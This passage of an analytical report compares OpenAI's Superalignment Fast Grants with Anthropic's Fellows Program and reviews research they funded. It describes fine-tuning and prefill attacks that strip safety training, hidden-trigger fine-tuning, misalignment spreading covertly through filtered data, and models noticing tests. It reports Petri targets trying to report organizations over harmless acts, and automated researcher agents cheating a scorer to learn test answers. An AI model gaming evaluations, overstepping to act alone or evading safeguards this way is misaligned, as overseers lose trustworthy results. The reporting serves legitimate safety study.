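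But the test measures a particular skill. The applicant who described the process in September 2025 didn't come from computer science and found the test hard, partly because it required organizing a program into classes, a standard technique in software engineering. A physicist who writes short scripts to analyze data may never have needed it. The same person's score can also change a lot. The Fail. Learn. Repeat. blogger finished with two minutes to spare in early 2025 but needed only about 35 minutes that September, and wondered whether the first attempt had fallen on a bad day. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, and it would mean that people who hear about the format in advance have an advantage.

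Asking for references restores some of the advantage of being known. One applicant wrote in March 2026 that a recruiter had approached them first, and that Anthropic contacted their references before sending the coding test. Another had to ask professors to fill in a form. A graduate student at a good university can meet either requirement without difficulty, but a self-taught programmer may not know anyone who can vouch for their research.

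The brainstorm comes closest to testing the ability to decide which experiments are worth running, which Leike had called the most important part of alignment research. It takes up 15 minutes of the 3 hours 35 minutes, or 7%. A senior alignment researcher asked the blogger two open-ended questions. The blogger sat in silence for about three minutes over the first one and thought of plenty of ideas later, on a walk. In *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, on the interview-preparation site Exponent, another applicant had to discuss how to make a model pursue its intended objectives. The interviewer gave almost no reaction, so the applicant couldn't tell whether to continue with an idea or drop it.

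Thinking aloud for fifteen minutes in an interview is not much like research, where people can spend a week on a question and ask a colleague. The format favors quick, confident talkers and people who have already read a lot about alignment, though it is hard to say what would be better. Mentors can help fellows choose experiments later, so the interviews mainly need to find people who can carry out the work.

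Mentor matching happens after these tests. For the first cohort, applications closed on January 20, 2025, and matching took place in March. Mentors propose the projects, so applicants don't need to bring one. For a newcomer, this may matter more than any of the published criteria. A newcomer applying to the Fast Grants had to explain why a project mattered for alignment before having done any alignment research, which is easier for someone who already knows the field.

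Anthropic hasn't published enough information to calculate an acceptance rate. It planned at most 15 places for the first cohort and has reported more than 200 fellows in total, which implies at least 185 places in later cohorts. It recruited for the May and July 2026 cohorts together, with a January 12 deadline, then held separate rounds for the autumn and for January 2027. Its calls for these rounds don't give the number of applicants or the size of each later cohort.

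### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI allowed itself much more time to choose its Safety Fellows than it had for the Fast Grants. It opened applications on April 6, 2026, closed them on May 3, and told applicants that it would notify the successful ones by July 25. That left 27 days to apply and 83 to decide, compared with 66 and 28 for the Fast Grants. With the same ten half-time reviewers, 83 days would allow almost 2,400 hours of reading and interviews, about three times as many as in 2024.

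OpenAI wrote that in choosing fellows it would put "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" ahead of specific credentials. The Fast Grants announcement had not mentioned judgment. OpenAI also welcomed applicants from social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction, whereas in 2023 it had mainly sought machine learning researchers. It did not announce how many fellows it would take.

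In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "actively looking" for people who wanted to work on alignment for the first time. The 2026 announcement has no such invitation, but nothing in it excludes newcomers, and a social scientist with a good study of how people use chatbots might well be new to alignment. OpenAI also required every applicant to name references, so applicants needed people willing to vouch for their work, even if it was in another field.

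## Research paid for by the Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI gave newcomers a research problem, weak-to-strong generalization, along with the money. At least five papers acknowledge a Fast Grant, and three of them study that problem or a close variant.

### The experiment that came with the grants

In their experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a large model, the student, on labels from a small model, the weak supervisor. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, shows roughly how well the large model can do with good supervision.

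They summarized each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has closed 15 of the 30 points between them, so its PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of zero. Accuracy alone would be hard to interpret, because 75% is close to the best possible score if the ceiling is 76% but disappointing if it is 95%. Researchers can calculate PGR only in experiments like this one, where the correct answers are known. For a superhuman model, nobody would have the answers needed to train the ceiling copy.

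GPT-4, the largest model in the experiments, used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to two-way choices. With labels from a model at about GPT-2's level, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered a median of only about 25%, but the adjustment that rewards GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The adjustment had little effect or hurt performance when student and supervisor were close in size.

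On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results improved when a small model supervised a medium-sized one, which then supervised a larger one.

The method did worst on reward modeling, where the student predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the invented example, recovering 10% would lift accuracy from 60% to 63%. Reward modeling was also the task closest to real alignment work, since it is a step in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and described their own methods as proofs of concept that were not ready to deploy.

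They also noticed that students often got worse when trained too long. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the reward data rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every example once, apparently because it had begun to learn its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. But the team could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which real supervisors of a superhuman model wouldn't have.

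One weakness of the analogy may have made the results look too good. GPT-4 was trained on text written by people who could already do these tasks, so the ability may have been easy to bring out. A model with superhuman knowledge would have acquired that knowledge without such examples, and supervisors might find it much harder to bring out.

### How to tell what the grants paid for

There appears to be no public list of the grants' results either, so the main evidence is again the acknowledgments in research papers. These are easy to check, but they leave out some of the funded work and can overstate the grants' role in the rest.

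This section misses papers that don't thank OpenAI, and some awards appear only in university news. Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 from OpenAI to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model, according to WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*. Ho's idea was that a mediocre chess player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games rarely reach the positions the mediocre player will face. The subject and amount both fit the Fast Grants, which ordinarily started at $100,000. But the university didn't name the program or mention a paper, so the award was probably a Fast Grant, and its results are unknown.

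Acknowledgments can also credit the grants with research that was already under way. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* thanks both the Fast Grants and a Microsoft research program, but it dates from March 2024, a month before the date TTIC gives for Zhiyuan Li's award. The authors may have heard from OpenAI earlier than Li did, or added the thanks in a later version. Either way, they must have done most of the research before any money could have reached them.

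Papers with many authors are also hard to attribute to the grants. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is a broad survey by a large group, and the grant supported only one of its authors, so it would be wrong to count the whole survey as a product of the grants.

An acknowledgment shows that an author received grant money at about the time of the work, but not that the work depended on it. A better test would compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but only OpenAI has the information to do that. The grants that are not acknowledged in these papers may have produced a great deal or very little.

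### Safety training that covers only the first few words

The most celebrated of the five papers, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examines why safety training is so easy to undo and traces several known weaknesses to one cause. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, who held a Fast Grant at Princeton, published it in June 2024 with six colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind.

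A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A safety-trained chatbot asked for help with a crime usually opens with a stock refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses to a test set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's safety depended on those opening words.

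They started with the base model, which had received no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of each answer and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. With Google's Gemma 7B, the same words reduced it from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing go on refusing. Safety training could therefore get nearly all its effect by changing just the first few tokens.

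To check this, the researchers compared the base and safety-trained models token by token using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The models differed a lot over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. If the safety-trained model did not refuse at the start, it tended to continue like the base model. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given the first 40, it did so 57.0% of the time.

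Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment" and attribute it to the training data. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining how to commit a crime and then switch to a refusal. RLHF doesn't supply such examples either, because it scores answers that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening. It therefore gets little practice in recovering from one.

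The researchers first tried supplying that practice. They wrote 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. After this training, the 42.1% fell to 2.8% and the 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of answer quality fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against attacks that add specially optimized text to a request. On the same test set, these still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

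#### The constrained training objective

The second remedy protects chatbots that customers fine-tune on their own data. Earlier research, much of it by Qi and several of the same colleagues, had shown that a few harmful examples can erase a chatbot's safety training. In the new experiments, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six fine-tuning updates. Most of the change was again in the first few tokens of its answers.

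Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token of the example answers more likely. Qi and colleagues designed an objective that also does this but slows down when an early token's probability rises far above its original value. For each example answer, it minimizes

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(pₜ/qₜ))

Here pₜ is the probability that the model in training gives to token t, qₜ is the probability that the original safety-trained model gives to the same token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The researchers choose βₜ, which controls how strongly the objective limits change from the original model at each position.

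The formula is easier to understand through its effect on an update. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it multiplies the update for each token by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so pₜ/qₜ and wₜ are both 1 and training proceeds at its normal speed. As the model makes a token more likely, the ratio grows and the multiplier shrinks. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

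If training has made the third token of an answer ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the multiplier is 2/(1 + 10²), or about 0.02, and learning on that token nearly stops. For the twentieth token, the same increase gives a multiplier of 2/(1 + 10^0.1), or about 0.89, and learning continues almost as before. A customer can therefore teach the model new material without changing how it begins an answer to a dangerous request.

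The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning and after each kind of fine-tuning on the same data.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary objective | Constrained objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach complete obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
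| Harmless summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Harmless math problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

A customer with no bad intentions could have accidentally caused the damage seen with the summaries. The constrained objective prevented most of that damage and hardly affected the quality of the summaries. It reduced performance more in mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and the constrained version reached 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the improvement. The constraint did not reduce Gemma's accuracy on the same problems.

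This defense works only if the company controls the training. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can impose the constrained objective on every customer, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can use the ordinary objective. The results also depend on GPT-4, which graded the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers counted only the worst grade as harmful, so some answers they counted as safe may still have been harmful. Qi and colleagues thought attackers might adapt to both remedies.

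The awards committee of ICLR (2025), a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper as one of three Outstanding Papers from an initial pool of 36. The award is strong evidence that specialists thought well of the paper, but not that any company has adopted the defenses. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, an article for Princeton, O'Regan (2025) reported that Prateek Mittal, one of the two senior authors, considered deeper safety training necessary but not sufficient. Peter Henderson, the other senior author, called it "a careful balancing act," because tighter constraints can make a chatbot less flexible.

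The tests used two small, old models. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the vulnerable point may have moved from the first words of the answer to the first words of the reasoning. Researchers would have to repeat the token-by-token comparison on newer models to find out.

OpenAI's contribution to this success is hard to isolate. Qi also had a Princeton fellowship, and the researchers thank Princeton and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety for the use of their computing clusters. Each experiment ran on a single machine with four high-end GPUs. A student fellowship's research money could have rented such a machine for thousands of hours, so the award was easily large enough for this kind of work even without the clusters. Qi, Mittal and Henderson had also published on fine-tuning attacks in 2023, before the grants existed, so OpenAI's money helped continue a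 promising line of research but probably didn't start it.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Li and Sanjeev Arora used their grant to study why weak-to-strong generalization happens. Burns and colleagues had suggested that a strong model has already learned the task in pretraining, so even flawed labels are enough to draw out that ability. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in models with no pretraining. OpenAI's grant supported Li and Arora, two of the six authors, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

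They studied random feature networks, which are simple enough for mathematicians to analyze exactly. Such a network has two layers. The connections in the first are random and never change, so each unit computes an arbitrary feature of the input. Training adjusts only the second layer, which sets the weight of each feature. The teacher learns from correct answers but has too few features to match them exactly. The student has many more features but is trained only on the teacher's answers.

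If the student trained for long enough on unlimited examples, it would reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, errors included, and its PGR would be zero. Stopping early avoids this because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns broad, simple patterns quickly and fine irregularities slowly. Here the correct answers consist mostly of broad patterns, while many of the teacher's errors are irregularities that come from its accidental choice of features. A student that stops early has therefore learned most of what is correct and few of the errors.

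This may explain why accuracy rose and then fell in the reward data of Burns and colleagues. It also weakens the argument that a high PGR shows a model drawing on hidden knowledge. Medvedev and colleagues write that the effect can arise "simply due to the size advantage of the student."

They also proved that, apart from special cases, the student's error can't be lower than roughly the square of the teacher's. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, the strong ceiling makes no errors, and constant factors are ignored. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could then have a student with an error as low as 0.01, which is a PGR of 90%. If the teacher's error were 0.5, the student's would be at least 0.25, a PGR of no more than 50%. The highest possible PGR therefore falls as the teacher gets worse. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar on language tasks, where PGR rose with the size of the supervisor.

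For alignment, the most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor's errors look like irregularities. Some human errors do, as when a tired person misreads an answer. But if people consistently prefer answers that sound confident, that preference is a broad, simple pattern. A student would probably learn it early, so stopping training sooner wouldn't remove it.

The networks also differ from GPT-4. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pointed out that Medvedev and colleagues assumed a teacher trained as well as possible and features that never change. Fine-tuning a real language model usually changes its features, and Burns and colleagues got better results when it did.

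Moniri and Hassani, of the University of Pennsylvania, therefore varied how the teacher learns. In simple linear models, they added a penalty on large weights, known as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting noise. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty could correct the problem. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, a student with the same kind of penalty could never outperform it. A student with a different kind of penalty, better suited to the task, could still beat a well-tuned teacher.

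They then looked at networks whose features do change. In these networks, a student could learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher while keeping what it had learned about the hard part in pretraining. This is close to what Burns and colleagues originally proposed. The two explanations are compatible, since size alone can produce some improvement and knowledge from pretraining can add more.

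Theorists have continued to work on the question. *From Linear to Nonlinear* extends the analysis to small convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, in which the student learns its own features. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, returns to random features. It concludes that a student can not just cut its error by a fixed fraction but also improve its scaling law, the rate at which the error falls as training resources grow. In October 2026, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* took up the squared relationship again. These papers show that OpenAI interested theorists in the problem, as Burns had hoped, regardless of who paid for the work.

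But this theory has so far done more to explain the effect than to improve chatbots. When TTIC announced the grant, Li hoped to find the theoretical basis and to design new algorithms. The paper with Medvedev provides the theoretical basis. OpenAI's team already knew its practical lesson, which is to stop training early, and it is still difficult to choose when to stop without correct answers.

The theory paper shares an author, Kaifeng Lyu, with Qi's. Another of its authors, Dingli Yu, gave Qi's group early feedback while at Princeton, where Arora is a professor and Li earned a doctorate. The program was international, but its two best-documented results come from researchers who already knew one another, which is one more reason not to treat the traceable papers as typical of all 50 grants.

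### Other ways around a weak supervisor

Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan had given a different explanation of weak-to-strong generalization in their May 2024 paper. Existing theory in their field, weak supervision, did not account for a student that corrects its teacher's mistakes or does well on examples the teacher was too unsure to label.

Their explanation depends on the student treating similar examples alike. For example, a teacher that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might get one sarcastic review wrong but most reviews like it right. The student can't copy that one mistake without also getting the similar reviews wrong, so it fits the teacher's labels better by ignoring the mistake. Lang and colleagues turned this into a mathematical bound on the student's error and showed how to check the conditions it requires on real data.

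But if the teacher gets every sarcastic review wrong, the similar examples all support the same error and the student will learn it. Although Lang and colleagues used different mathematics from Medvedev's group, both results are most encouraging when a supervisor's mistakes are scattered. They give little reassurance about mistakes that people make every time, which would do the most damage in RLHF.

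*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* avoids mistaken labels by asking people to judge only what they can judge well. Burns and colleagues had described this as a variant of their own problem, in which supervisors label easy examples reliably and leave hard ones unlabeled. The paper, by researchers who work on reasoning in language models, trains reward models on easier math problems and uses them to evaluate solutions to harder ones. The reward models remained useful on the harder problems, which suggests that a model can sometimes learn what a good solution looks like from cases simple enough for people to check.

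Mathematics suits this approach because the rules for a valid step are the same in easy and hard problems. Studying flaws in short programs might not teach someone to recognize a dangerous flaw in a million lines of code, since some flaws arise only from the way many parts interact. The researchers could also confirm their results because the hard problems had known answers. In the situation OpenAI was worried about, people would have to trust the reward model on problems without known answers to check it against.

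## Research produced by Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic's fellows are easier to trace than the Fast Grants winners because the company publishes many of their papers on its own blogs and usually credits the program. When it advertised the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. By that autumn, it said instead that over 65% of its fellows had published work from their fellowship.

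Both figures count fellows rather than papers, so two fellows who write one paper together both count. The 130 or more fellows implied by the newer figure may therefore have written far fewer than 130 papers. Some fellows had probably not finished, which could explain the lower percentage without later fellows having done worse. For example, if 40 of the 200 were still working or waiting to publish, 130 would be 81% of the other 160. Anthropic may also be counting different things, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or publish software without a paper.

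Neither percentage measures how good the papers are, how much of the work the fellows did, or what they would have written without the program. Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to be a first or joint first author, but a fellow listed fifth of eight authors could count toward the 80%. A high rate is also to be expected when mentors pitch the ideas, because an experienced researcher is unlikely to pitch something that can't be done in four months.

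### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le and their coauthors reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans. If a mentor proposed this idea too, the fellows deserve more credit for the experiments than for the question.

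The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the owl more often than before. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a later study of the same effect.

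The fellows found that misalignment can spread in the same way as the harmless preference for owls. They also used code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a student model can become misaligned by training on reasoning that looks aligned but comes from a misaligned teacher. Developers often train models on text from other models and check that text for bad content, but in this case there is none to find.

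Anthropic reports that the effect appears only when teacher and student share a base model, the version of a model before it learns to act as an assistant. This suggests that the instruction to love owls slightly changes which digits the teacher favors, and that a student with the same parameters can most easily imitate those digits by making the same internal change. A student with different parameters would imitate them in some way unrelated to owls. If the numbers instead contained a coded message about owls, any capable model might be able to learn it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) later described the effect as most consistent when the two models have the same origin, but not exclusive to that case.

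The most serious challenge came from the University of Chicago. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a shortcut in the training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of parameters, and B and A are two much thinner tables that training fills in. α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, is the width of the thin tables. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Cloud and Le's team used rank 8 for the open-weight models they tested.

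Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per dataset and a range of ranks. They asked each student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf after training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the share was 8.9%. All the students trained with the standard system prompt of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A system prompt is the text that tells a model what it is before a conversation starts.

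| LoRA rank | Same system prompt in the test | No system prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference was strong at middle LoRA ranks, weaker at high ones, and absent when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. It also nearly vanished when they left out the system prompt. In Qwen, switching off LoRA's corrections only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed nearly all of the preference.

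Subliminal learning still matters, even though these results make it look fragile. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, and a company that gives its chatbot the same system prompt in training and in use creates the conditions in which the effect was strongest. When Nief and colleagues used a ChatGPT system prompt in both stages, the wolf's share reached 97.9%. They also found the effect for more animals than the original team had, including eagles at rank 64, though not in Meta's Llama 3.1. They couldn't settle the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the original team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

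*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced subliminal learning to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers pushed a teacher along that direction instead of prompting it, students trained on its data mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the unmodified model. When they removed the direction from the model that generated the training data, the effect did not occur. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) showed that a student can also pick up something close to the teacher's preference instead of the preference itself. A test that asks only about the teacher's exact trait would miss that.

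The student doesn't even need to train on the teacher's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had the student write several answers and a second model, the judge, score them. The judge had a hidden preference and wrote nothing that the student saw. In their analysis, the preference spreads in proportion to a covariance:

change in the student's preference ∝ Cov(judge's score, sensitivity of the answer)

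An answer's sensitivity is how much more likely the student would be to write it if the student shared the preference. Rewarding answers moves the student toward the preference if the judge tends to score more sensitive answers higher, but the preference doesn't transfer if the covariance between score and sensitivity is zero. Models increasingly grade other models during training, so transfer through grading may matter more in practice than transfer through lists of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports experiments on successive generations of students, in which a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in its successors.

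### Persona vectors

Fellows also led the 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as a tendency to flatter. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find a trait's direction using only a plain-language description of the trait.

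The description is the starting point for two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The researchers average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

In a real model, the persona vector v has thousands of entries, but an invented example with two shows how it works. Suppose the activations for flattering answers average (4, 6) and those for plain answers average (1, 2). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Researchers can monitor the model by measuring how far the activations for a new answer have moved along this direction. Activations of (2.5, 4) are halfway from plain to flattering, so they would be a warning sign even if the answer's wording looked fine.

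To change the model's behavior, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + αv

With α = −0.5, the activations in the example move from (2.5, 4) back to (1, 2), the plain average. A positive α makes the trait stronger, which is useful for checking that the direction controls it. Neither change requires retraining, so this method might repair a model when fine-tuning has accidentally changed its character.

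The method works well only if the two groups differ mainly in the trait being studied. If the flattering answers in the example were also longer, part of the vector would represent length, and subtracting it would make the model's answers shorter as well as less flattering. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

Other researchers have since extracted ten vectors, one for each end of psychology's Big Five personality dimensions, and found that they could adjust several traits at once by adding and subtracting them. The study that traced subliminal learning to a single direction is further evidence that models often represent traits as single directions.

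### Petri, an automated auditor

To test whether a model would deceive its user under pressure, researchers traditionally have to invent a situation, write the emails and tools it requires, run the model, and read the results. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses other models to do most of this work. Anthropic credits its development to the Fellows Program and, in its 2026 announcement of the second version, also credits MATS, a separate mentoring program for AI safety researchers. The general idea predates Petri, as Anthropic's staff had already tested Claude 4 with automated auditing agents.

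A researcher begins by writing a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe what to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target, the model under test, to support destructive plans. The auditor makes a plan and starts a conversation. It can write the target's system prompt, invent tools for it, and make up their results. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. It can also write the first words of the target's reply, which exploits the weak point that Qi and colleagues had studied with their Fast Grant.

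When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception, sycophancy and overall misaligned behavior. People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In the pilot, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Average scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

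Those averages are hard to interpret on their own, because anyone can raise or lower them by choosing harder or easier scenarios. Controlled changes to one scenario are more informative. In tests on whistleblowing, the target model worked for a fictional organization and found evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Models were much less likely to report it when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, and somewhat less likely when the organization's leaders weren't involved. Some tried to report an organization even when its supposed crime was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that they were following the pattern of a familiar story rather than weighing the harm.

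Claude Sonnet 4.5 also speculated about whether someone was testing it, which makes its good score less convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this problem by rewriting the seed instructions to be more specific and less suspicious, and by adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible message before the target sees it. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. The team could measure only the awareness that models stated, so it doesn't know how much unstated awareness remains. Some models also took fewer drastic actions in the new version, apparently because they overlooked the better-hidden temptations.

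Realism is still a problem when the target writes software. In another study, Anthropic asked a model to compare Petri's transcripts with real ones from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pick the more realistic. The model picked Petri's 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't distinguish them. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%.

The second version also relied less on one company's models for grading. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran 181 seed instructions on every target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored all 362 of a target's transcripts, for a total of 1,086 judgments per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well, ahead of the others.

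Petri has had more practical use than any other project described here. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software, so that other companies would have more reason to trust results about Claude.

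### Tools for tracing a model's steps

Fellows built the program's circuit-tracing tools by extending a method that staff had invented. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had worked out how to draw an attribution graph, a map of the internal steps that lead a model to its next word. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, fellows mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, then built software that draws these graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names the two fellows as the developers and credits a partner organization, Decode Research, with putting the tools on a public website. The fellows are joint first authors of the paper.

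*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) replaces parts of a language model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activity into features, each ideally standing for one recognizable concept. It then graphs how strongly each feature affects the others and the final word. The team tried it on a small Google model that had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, as Anthropic staff had seen in other models.

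To check that the model was using those features, the fellows multiplied their activity by −4 and turned up the features for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. The software works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. It can't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, and people still have to label the features by hand.

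Hanna already had experience in this area of machine learning, with a position at the University of Amsterdam and earlier papers on finding circuits in language models. Anthropic doesn't identify which papers came from its fellows with backgrounds in physics or mathematics. So although the projects it publicizes most are good evidence of what fellows can do, they are poor evidence of how complete outsiders would perform.

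### Fellows' papers from 2026

Several of the program's 2026 papers study how much alignment research AI systems can do themselves. The Superalignment team's original plan was to have AI systems do this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the problem that OpenAI had suggested to Fast Grants applicants. They did part of the research in the Fellows Program. Jan Leike and Joe Benton, both listed as mentors in the program, are among the paper's five authors. The topic fits the mentors' existing interests.

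Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum as they tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) by a small open-weight student model trained with an even smaller teacher. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's team had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 23%. The agents reached 97% after five days and 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000, a little more than a fellow's monthly compute budget.

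Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' two best methods worked on new subjects. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers also used one of the agents' leading methods to try to improve Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's real training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels, and trains the student on them. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4 by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents seem to have found methods that suited two particular small models.

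The agents also cheated in ways that the researchers had not predicted. They couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score back. Some changed a single prediction, submitted the set again, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

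In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, expanded the work from one problem to ten, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen, the first author, is listed as a fellow, and Kirchner as a member of Anthropic's staff. Wen, now listed at the University of California, Berkeley, was a first author of the earlier paper.

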